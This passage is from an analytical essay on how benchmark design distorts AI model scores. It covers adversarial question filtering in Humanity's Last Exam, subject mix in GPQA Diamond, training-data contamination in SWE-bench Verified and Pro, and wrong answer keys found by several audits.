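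The filter also lowers scores. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 53.8% on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard but 2.7% on HLE. HLE questions are harder, and guessing earns 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, but much of the gap arises because GPT-4o was one of the models used to filter out questions that AI could already answer. Even if one of these models could answer 90% of the questions that experts might write on a subject, it would score close to zero, because the filter would keep only questions from the other 10%.

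The score isn't exactly zero because models don't always give the same answer twice. A model that gets a question right half the time has an even chance of failing the check and may then answer correctly in the real test. The Nature version says the low scores are "partially by design" and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The filter also lets through questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

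Phan and colleagues report accuracy by subject. The table compares o1, which they used as a filter, with DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which they didn't. It covers the questions without images. The last row gives each of the eight groups equal weight.

| Subject group | o1 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | o3-mini, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.4 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| Biology and medicine | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
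| Physics | 6.9 | 5.4 | 15.3 |
| Computer science and AI | 8.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Humanities and social science | 8.8 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Chemistry | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Engineering | 4.8 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| Other | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Item average | 7.8 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Subject average | 7.8 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

For o1, the two averages are identical, because the filter had removed nearly everything it could answer in any subject and left it with low, fairly even accuracy. The mix matters much more for o3-mini, which is twice as accurate in maths as in most other subjects. HLE's large maths share raises o3-mini's score from 10.0% to 13.4% and its lead over DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 points to 4.9. DeepSeek-R1 is ahead in the humanities, although only by about 20 right answers to 10, judging by the percentages. The choice of subjects thus had little effect on the scores of the models HLE was filtered against,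 but it could considerably affect the scores of their successors.

After the release, the organisers removed questions with answers that were easy to find online. To identify them, they ran models with and without web search and examined the questions that only the searching models got right. This probably removed more questions about recorded facts than questions that call for a new calculation, which would favour maths again.

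### Expert filtering and organic chemistry in GPQA

GPQA's builders filtered their questions by testing them on people instead of models. A question entered the Diamond subset only if both expert reviewers accepted the answer and at most one of three outsiders got it right. This removed questions that outsiders could look up, and probably removed more questions from subjects where specialists often disagree. It also made the outsiders look weak, because their accuracy on the subset could not be above one third.

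*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) lists 93 chemistry questions (47%), 86 physics questions (43%) and 19 biology questions (10%) among Diamond's 198. On 19 questions, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a Diamond score provides very little information about biology.

Organic chemistry makes up about two thirds of the chemistry questions in GPQA (144 of 214), by Runcie and colleagues' count. If the proportion is the same in Diamond, organic chemistry accounts for just under a third of that subset. *Theoria* (2026), which tests a system for checking the steps of a model's reasoning, used 65 Diamond problems, of which 22 (34%) were in organic chemistry. Organic chemistry therefore seems to have about three times the weight of all of biology in Diamond, which few readers would expect from the description "graduate-level science".

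The large share of organic chemistry would matter most if models' remaining mistakes were concentrated there, which several results make plausible. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that the reasoning models of early 2025 did worse in chemistry and biology than in physics, even though they wrote their longest solutions for chemistry problems. On ChemIQ, the best reasoning models of 2025 got only 50% to 57% right. *ScienceArena* (2026), which uses questions from recent science olympiads, reports 78.4% for physical chemistry, 71.8% for organic structures, and 34.7% for stereochemistry, which deals with the arrangement of atoms in space.

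None of these results shows where the remaining errors on GPQA Diamond are. ChemIQ and ScienceArena are different tests, and ScienceArena's subfield scores count each model's answer separately, so some of those scores rest on few distinct questions. In *Theoria*, the checking system could certify only 7 of the 22 answers in organic chemistry, compared with all 7 in general physics. But an uncertified answer isn't necessarily wrong. The model that supplied the answers got 59 of the 65 problems right, so at least 9 of the 15 uncertified answers in organic chemistry were correct.

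The top models now get few GPQA Diamond questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. Even if all seven were in organic chemistry, the model would still have answered roughly 88% of the organic chemistry questions correctly. Some of the seven may also have faulty answer keys. Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. In September the top ten models on Vals AI's leaderboard were within 2.3 points of one another, a difference of four or five questions. A model's rank now depends on a handful of questions, and the topics of those questions matter more than the topic mix of all 198.

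### Representative items or hard items

Bean and colleagues advise builders to define the full range of tasks they want to measure, then sample from it at random or by strata (a set number of items from each part). They argue that a small, well-designed set can support stronger conclusions than a large one and costs less to run. They also warn that if the original sample is unrepresentative, enlarging it with synthetic items, as builders did in 47.5% of the cases reviewed, can make the larger set unrepresentative too.

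A balanced pool of candidates won't stay balanced if the filters that follow remove more from some subjects than from others. To control the final mix, builders have to fill each subject's quota after the last filter, as TIMSS developers do when they choose from a surplus of tested questions. This takes many attempts when the filter is severe. HLE needed about 28 attempts for every public question, so at that rate 250 history questions would take about 7,000 attempts, and more if models were good at history.

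Builders of hard tests can reply that representative questions are a waste of effort if every leading model can answer them. A question helps distinguish two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. When two models make seven and nine mistakes on GPQA Diamond, at most 16 of its 198 questions can separate them. Epoch AI argues along these lines that new benchmarks must target areas where models still struggle. HLE was hard enough to separate models that came out after its release. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leaders in 2025 but are now well behind the frontier, scored 25.3% and 21.6%, a gap about three times its standard error.

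This is a good defence of HLE as a way to rank models, with two qualifications. First, models that served as filters are at a disadvantage, because the builders removed the questions those models could answer and kept ones that only their rivals could. A fair comparison needs models that played no part in the selection. Second, the ranking applies only to HLE's own mix of topics. That mix may be close enough for anyone interested mainly in mathematical and scientific reasoning, but o3-mini's results show that much of a lead on HLE can come from maths.

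The defence is weaker when the benchmark is used to measure progress. A rise from 3% to 25% on a fixed set of questions is a real improvement, but the filter made the starting score artificially low. The same models could have improved by much less, or by more, on questions not selected for difficulty. Early gains may also come disproportionately from fixing the weaknesses that the filter picked out.

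The argument fails for estimating how capable a model is, because the score depends heavily on which models the builders used to reject questions. The same problem affects comparisons with people. The Nature version presents low HLE scores as evidence of a marked gap between models and the frontier of human expertise. Such a gap may well have existed, but HLE can't show its size. Each question came from someone who already knew the answer, and the organisers kept it only if the models got it wrong. If they had asked models to write the questions and kept only those that the experts got wrong, the models would have appeared to be ahead.

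## Contamination concentrated in overrepresented topics

Leaked items raise a benchmark's scores, and there is little reason to expect them to be spread evenly across subjects. If the subject with the largest share of the items also has the most leaks, the inflation in that subject's score gets the most weight in the overall score.

### Adding leaks to the formula

Let $c_k$ be the share of items in subdomain $k$ that leaked to a model, and $m_k$ the model's accuracy on those items. If $p_k$ now means the accuracy the model would have without any leaks, the observed score is

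$$S_{\text{obs}} = \sum_k w_k\,\big[(1-c_k)\,p_k + c_k m_k\big] .$$

Subtracting the leak-free score $S$ gives the amount that the leaks add:

$$S_{\text{obs}} - S = \sum_k w_k\,c_k\,(m_k - p_k) .$$

A leak therefore matters most in a large subdomain where the model would otherwise have done badly. The formula assumes that leaked items are about as hard as the rest of their subdomain.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model's true accuracy is 60% in every subdomain. If 100 items have leaked and the model gets all of them right, it gains 40 right answers, because it would have got 60 of them right anyway. Its score rises from 60% to 64%. If the leaks fall evenly across the test, every subdomain also rises to 64%. If all 100 lie in one subdomain of 200 items, that subdomain rises from 60% to 80% and the others stay at 60%. The total is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from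 it where the leaks are.

The location of the leaks matters to a reader who cares about a different mix of subdomains. When the leaks are concentrated in one subdomain, they add 20 points for someone who cares only about that subdomain, but only one point for someone whose target distribution gives it 5%. They can also put a weaker model ahead. A model with 62% accuracy in every subdomain and no leaked items is better at everything, but it scores 62% against the contaminated model's 64%. The uncontaminated model would score higher if the affected subdomain, with half its items still leaked, made up less than 10% of the test.

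An accuracy of 80% in one subdomain might come from a leak or from real skill, and researchers need evidence beyond scores to tell them apart. They have gathered a lot of it about the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

### The mix of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each of its 500 items starts from an issue (a bug report or request) posted on GitHub, where programmers share code. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Automatic tests check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 with clear descriptions and apparently fair tests.

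The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified all involve Python code and come from only 12 repositories. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites. The five largest repositories supply over 80% of the issues and the five smallest only about 8%. A ten-point improvement on Django issues alone would therefore raise a model's overall score by almost five points. A model that failed every issue from the five smallest repositories could still score about 92%.

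The mix is also narrow in other ways. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the issues as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could fix about 90% of the issues in under an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Compared with the work of a company that mostly designs new features, the benchmark heavily overrepresents small bug fixes in old web code.

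### Why popular repositories are likely to leak

To create an item, builders need an issue with a known fix and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Large, popular projects have many such issues. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose repositories for a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. They started with 8,577 Python repositories that had more than 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. They then required, among other things, more than 200 issues and proposed changes, more than 200 copies made by other users, and an open-source licence. That left 2,609 repositories, and 93 of them supplied the 1,319 items in the first release.

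The same features (public code, a licence that permits reuse and many copies made by other users) make a repository likely to end up in training data. Brand and Denain note that open training datasets such as The Stack contain GitHub issues and proposed changes as well as code. They consider it safe to assume that current models were trained on these repositories, their later changes and even the issues. Popularity thus tends to increase both $w_k$, the repository's share of the test, and $c_k$, the share of its items that leaked.

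Estimates of the leaked share vary with the model and the method. Zhou and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model, and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of the full SWE-bench there (cited in Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*). If 10.6% of every repository's items had leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 60% that remembered all the leaked fixes would gain about four percentage points.

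Newer models appear to remember more. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to several models piece by piece, without any code, and human experts checked the answers for details the models hadn't been given. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the items. But these signs included naming an affected file, which a model might do from general knowledge of the repository. The models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the items, and this figure is probably a better guide to $c_k$.

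It is unclear whether Django has leaked more than the smaller repositories. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, checked whether its results depended on a repository's stars and found almost no relationship. But every repository in SWE-bench Verified is popular, so the check couldn't rule out leaks that affect all of them.

A similar problem weakens an early argument that contamination was limited. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper's finding that an issue's difficulty doesn't correlate with its date. If models had memorised older issues, they should solve those more easily. But Prathifkumar and colleagues cite another study, which found that 94% of SWE-bench issues are older than the training cutoffs of the most common models. Nearly all of the issues could therefore have leaked, so the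 lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that contamination was limited.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that was not in the issue, such as a particular function name, so a correct patch could fail.

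OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company's staff had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

This case shows how leaks and faulty tests can interact. When an item is nearly impossible to solve without having seen the fix, $p_k$ is close to zero, so remembering the fix adds almost a full item to the score. If memory explained all 31 items, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark, it would have added about six points to GPT-5.2's score. The best published score had risen by the same amount, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the announcement.

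OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. GPT-5 had the fix and 15 turns to elicit details that the other model hadn't been given. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or the exact task description for some items. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix of a Django item from its ID alone.

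These results show that some items had leaked to all three models, but not how many. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI released examples without labels for individual items. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the leaked share for each repository. Three of the four contamination examples in OpenAI's post come from Django, but so do nearly half of all items, so this could easily happen even if every repository had leaked equally.

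A model can also find a fix during the test. A repository normally stores its full history, so a copy made today includes the fix for an issue from 2019. Epoch AI, whose page *SWE-bench Verified* now marks the benchmark as "Flawed", says it deletes all history from after the issue and blocks network access.

### Comparing old items with fresh ones

The main way to estimate how much leaks have raised a score is to test the model on fresh items, which appeared after its training ended. If it does much worse on these than on the old items, it may have remembered the old answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's test of GPT-4 on Codeforces problems worked this way. But the gap between the two scores has three parts. With primes marking the fresh test, which has no leaks,

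$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{fresh}} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k c_k (m_k - p_k)}_{\text{leaks}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w_k - w'_k)\,p_k}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w'_k\,(p_k - p'_k)}_{\text{difficulty}} .$$

A model's score can differ between two tests because their domain mix differs, even without contamination. Suppose a model that has seen none of the test issues fixes 70% of Django issues and 50% of other issues. It would score 60% on a test that is half Django and 54% on one that is a fifth Django, and someone could easily mistake the six-point drop for evidence of contamination. Comparing scores separately for each repository removes the effect of the mix, but fresh issues from the same repository may still be harder or easier than the old ones.

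Differences in difficulty can also hide leaks. Brand and Denain mention that SWE-bench Multimodal, the paper introducing a related benchmark, reports that a model did better on issues from after its training cutoff. The sample was small, and those issues may have been easier.

Another version of the method sorts old items by how closely they resemble the training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar items in two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Here too, difficulty could explain the gaps, because simple exercises are more likely to have close copies online.

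### SWE-bench repositories and others

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) compared issues from several sources. They gave ten models only an issue's text and its repository's name, and asked which file needed to change. Without seeing the code, the models had to infer the file from the issue, guess it or remember it. The table shows the average accuracy across the ten models, calculated from the published charts. The last column excludes issues that mention file paths or import statements, which can reveal the answer.

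| Source of the issues | All issues (%) | Issues without such clues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Mostly newer issues, same repositories | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Other popular Python repositories | 50.4 | 37.4 |

Accuracy is 17 points lower on the newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified, although both come from the same repositories. A plausible cause is that the models memorized particular issues. The clearer descriptions in SWE-bench Verified probably explain only a few points, because the models did nearly as well on the rest of SWE-bench, which wasn't selected for clarity in the same way. The newer issues could still be harder for other reasons.

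Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular issues and have also adapted to the 12 repositories as a whole. The averages in the table support the first claim much better than the second. If familiarity with the repositories helped much, models should do better on newer issues from them than on issues from other repositories, but the two averages are almost equal. The study's text gives a higher range for the newer issues (50% to 68%) than its chart does (43% to 59%). If the higher range is correct, familiarity with the repositories may help somewhat.

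The same researchers also gave eight models the lines of code just before each change in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to continue the code. Each model exactly reproduced at least one changed section for 12% to 32% of the items. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a changed section may be a single line that a good programmer would also write, and the researchers did not run this test on newer issues for comparison.

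Prathifkumar and colleagues set two Claude models a harder task, naming every file that the fix changed. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but on only 12% to 17% of those in two other collections, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. The researchers take this gap as a sign that the models had seen many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in training.

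But part of the gap comes from the number of files involved. In a second experiment, the model also saw a list of the repository's files. It named at least one correct file for 87% of the SWE-rebench issues from January 2025, slightly more than the 84% for SWE-bench Verified. But it named all the correct files for only 43% of those SWE-rebench issues. For the other 44% it named some but not all, so at least that many must have needed changes to more than one file. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 8% for SWE-bench Verified. Naming every file is therefore harder on SWE-rebench, even for a model that has seen neither benchmark.

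Some advantage remains after allowing for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only the issue text, named at least one correct file for 73% of SWE-bench Verified items, compared with 35% of the January SWE-rebench issues. The difference is twofold, compared with fourfold on the stricter measure.

### Disguising the same items

Chen and colleagues avoided most of the confound by keeping the items and changing how they looked. They reworded each issue, renamed the repository's files and functions, reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but worked the same way. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` throughout. Automated tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code still had the original bug and no new ones. The topics stayed the same, and the difficulty should have stayed similar for anyone who had never seen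 the code.

| Model | Original items (%) | Disguised items (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

The Gemini model was tested on only the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. For the other three models, changing only the names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues lowered them by at most two points. The models also took many more steps on the disguised items, and for the two models with published breakdowns, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the code.

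To check whether the disguise itself makes items harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but the sample is too small to settle the question. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter, and a similar drop here would be only four or five issues.

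The results also show that simply comparing scores on old and fresh items can overstate the effect of familiarity. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points lower on the fresh issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Disguising the old items lowered its score by only 11 points, so familiarity probably explains less than half of the gap. The rest would then come from differences in the mix and difficulty of the items, although the model may still have remembered some of the disguised ones.

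### Leaks that favour particular models

Leaks affect rankings more when models differ in how much they remember. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build whole programs from a specification, with public GitHub projects as the originals. To measure copying, it split each model's code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or symbol) and calculated the share that also occurred in the original. That share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and on no tasks for eight other models.

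High overlap on long sequences between a model's solution and the original is good evidence of memorization, but low overlap doesn't rule it out, since a model can remember how a fix works and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and writing tests, found little overlap between models' successful solutions and the originals. It treats this as a sign that models aren't simply reciting answers, but not as proof that the benchmark is free of contamination.

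*SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic screens several coding benchmarks for memorised items and leaves the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This removes known leaks but can change the domain mix. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, removing the 100 leaked ones would reduce the affected subdomain's share from 20% to 11%. If the flagged items differ between models, each model also gets a slightly different test.

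### Legitimate training on the tested topics

A model that has learned from a lot of Django code should be better at fixing Django, including issues that nobody has reported yet. This raises $p_k$ in the formula but not $c_k$, because it isn't contamination. A company that runs its website on Django will benefit. But SWE-bench Verified gives this gain a large weight, though it may be worth little to other users. Brand and Denain note that most software engineers work on private code that models won't have seen.

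Chen and colleagues' disguise doesn't separate these two effects, because new names make it harder to recall a particular fix and also hide vocabulary that a model may have learned from Django's manuals. The 6 to 14 points therefore measure how much models gain from all kinds of familiarity, including leaked items.

Testing models on new issues from familiar and unfamiliar repositories can help separate general knowledge of a repository from memory of its old fixes, because that memory mostly doesn't help with new issues. Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench-Live uses issues from 2024 onwards. The success rate was about 23% in the repositories it shares with SWE-bench and 19% in the others, even though the others are smaller and should be easier to search. This suggests that familiarity gives a real but modest advantage.

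*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* simulates a leak and compares it with legitimate training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of OLMoE, an open model with publicly documented training data, on 2,000 problems from the training set of MATH, a maths benchmark, and a second copy on 2,000 problems from the MATH test set. They then gave both copies and three other models the MATH test and a broader maths test drawn from nine benchmarks.

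| Model | MATH (%) | Mix of nine maths benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, trained on test problems | 84 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 26 |
| OLMoE, trained on training problems | 10 | 16 |

The leak put OLMoE 53 points ahead of every other model on MATH, but it came only fourth on the broader test. The same amount of legitimate training on the same kind of problem left the other copy in last place on both. (The results don't include OLMoE without extra training, so they don't show whether the legitimate training helped at all.)

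The 84% score is surprisingly high. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so 2,000 leaked ones could account for at most 40 points. To reach 84%, the model would also have had to solve 73% of the unseen problems, which is hard to believe of a model that got 22% on the broader test. The researchers probably evaluated it mainly on the leaked problems. If so, the 84% measures how well it memorised them, not how a 40% leak would affect a full MATH score.

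On the broader test, the copy trained on test problems still beat the other by six points, but it could have done so without learning more maths. If leaked MATH problems made up just 8% of the mix, a 74-point advantage on them would account for the whole difference. A broad mix therefore reduces the effect of a leak from one source but doesn't eliminate it. The effect would shrink much less if most of the sources had leaked, as may be the case for popular code repositories.

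### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks and a broader mix. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Tessl, a software company, puts the total at 1,865 tasks, including a held-out set and a set of commercial code. The tasks come from 41 repositories, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*.

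Private code should leak less, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also keeps some of its tasks private to limit leaks. But a model may score lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified for reasons other than leaked answers, because the two benchmarks also differ in programming languages, repositories and task length.

In February 2026 OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But Ganhotra notes that in April OpenAI attached a warning about "evidence of memorization" to GPT-5.5's score on the public tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch AI prevents this kind of leak by deleting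 later history.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

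The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. It could have done so without leaked answers, because the tests for some broken tasks accept incomplete fixes, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated detail that a test demands. But it could also have remembered the detail from the original fix, and a pass doesn't show which happened.

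## Wrong answer keys concentrated in some subjects

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro reject correct patches, just as a wrong answer key on a knowledge test marks correct answers wrong. An item has an answer-key error if its official answer or automatic test is wrong, ambiguous or unfair. Like leaks, these errors can cluster in particular subjects, but they usually lower scores instead of raising them.

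### The highest score a perfect solver can get

Let $e_k$ be the share of items in subdomain $k$ that have a wrong key. Someone who answers every question correctly loses those items and gets about $1-e_k$ in that subdomain. The best score on the whole test is therefore

$$C = 1 - \sum_k w_k e_k .$$

If a subject makes up 10% of a test and 30% of its answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver loses only 3 points on the whole test because of those errors, but scores 70% in that subject.

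For a real model, let $p_k$ be its accuracy on the items with correct keys and $q_k$ the chance that it gives the official answer when that answer is wrong. Its observed accuracy is $(1-e_k)\,p_k + e_k q_k$. If $q_k$ is zero for two models, wrong keys multiply the gap between them in that subject by $1-e_k$, which has the same effect as lowering the subject's weight from $w_k$ to $w_k(1-e_k)$. Wrong keys therefore change the effective domain mix as well as the level of the score. But $q_k$ can be above zero, because a model may guess, make the same mistake as the question's author or have memorized a leaked key, so in principle it could score higher than the perfect solver.

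Error rates can differ widely between the subjects of one benchmark. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) rechecked MMLU questions by hand and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, compared with an estimated 6.5% of the whole test. Their count includes unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys. If a perfect solver were marked wrong on every flawed virology question, its average across MMLU's subjects would drop by one percentage point.

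### FutureHouse's audit of HLE

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It had tried its agent on these questions and found some of the official answers puzzling, so it used the agent and human experts to compare the answers with published research. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the official answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the questions. The Decoder reported this result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

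One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and doesn't appear in published lists of the noble gases in terrestrial matter. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable once opened in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules. A model that gave the answer they considered correct would be marked wrong, and FutureHouse found a misleading slide online that could lead a search tool to the official answer.

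FutureHouse blamed the wrong answer keys on the way HLE rewarded questions that models got wrong. Human review was a limited safeguard, because Phan and colleagues didn't require reviewers to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Screening out questions that models answer correctly can also concentrate errors. Fewer than a fifth of the attempts got past the models, so if 5% of all attempts had wrong keys and every one of those got through, they would make up about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. The effect is strongest in subjects where models do well, because the screening removes most of the sound questions and leaves the faulty ones.

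HLE seems to have about 320 text-only questions in biology and chemistry, judging by the accuracies its organisers published. At FutureHouse's rate, about 93 of them have wrong keys, which is 3.7% of HLE's 2,500 questions. A perfect solver would then score at most 96.3%, even if every other key were right. FutureHouse's margin of error puts the loss between 3.2 and 4.2 points. That margin doesn't cover mistakes by the auditors, or cases where the official answer is right and the published paper is wrong.

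Phan and colleagues responded with their own expert reviews, which found about 18% disagreement on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. When they counted a question as faulty if a single reviewer dissented, a method they consider close to FutureHouse's, the rate rose to 25%. That rise could be explained entirely by reviewers wrongly disputing about 9% of the sound answers. Requiring more than one dissent reduces such false alarms, but it can also miss a real error that only one specialist would notice. The true rate could therefore lie anywhere between the two estimates. Phan and colleagues add that 18% is typical of difficult expert-level benchmarks.

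"Humanity's Last Exam" estimates a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. If every disputed answer is wrong, a perfect solver would score 84.6%. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of HLE and have an error rate of about 18%, so the rate in the other subjects would have to be just under 15%. By these figures, errors are only slightly more common in the subjects that FutureHouse audited. Maths lowers the maximum score more because it supplies 41% of the questions. A 15% error rate in maths would take about 6 points off a perfect solver's score, about twice the loss from biology, medicine and chemistry combined.

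FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions it had validated, and HLE's organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its official answer and its explanation, while several AI models attempted it eight times. Staff experts then decided which questions to accept, and accepted 668 (27%) unchanged.

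In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs that would preserve what each question was meant to test. Models generated further repairs, and the staff experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are labelled uncertain because the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge, outside references or assumptions needed to settle them.

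These totals don't mean 73% of HLE's answers were wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed formatting. In computer science, formatting accounted for 94.6% of the defects in question texts. Some repairs are also debatable. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. It asks for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1, because drafting and checking run differently on real hardware and produce slightly different numbers. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

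The published error rates by subject cover only the questions that failed the first stage. Among these, reviewers judged 36.8% of the maths answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. If each subject failed the first stage at the same rate as HLE as a whole, about 27% of all maths answers and 28% of all biology and medicine answers would be wrong. The biology and medicine figure is close to FutureHouse's. The maths figure suggests that wrong keys are not mainly a biology problem, and the wrong maths answers alone would lower HLE's ceiling by about 11 points.

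In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers in this group and left about two thirds to three quarters undecided. These figures show that the answers are hard to check, but they don't give an error rate.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five attempts per question. The last two columns cover only questions whose text or answer changed.

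| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, repaired (%) | Revised questions, original (%) | Revised questions, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

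Overall scores rose by about 8 to 12 points. The order of the six models didn't change, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

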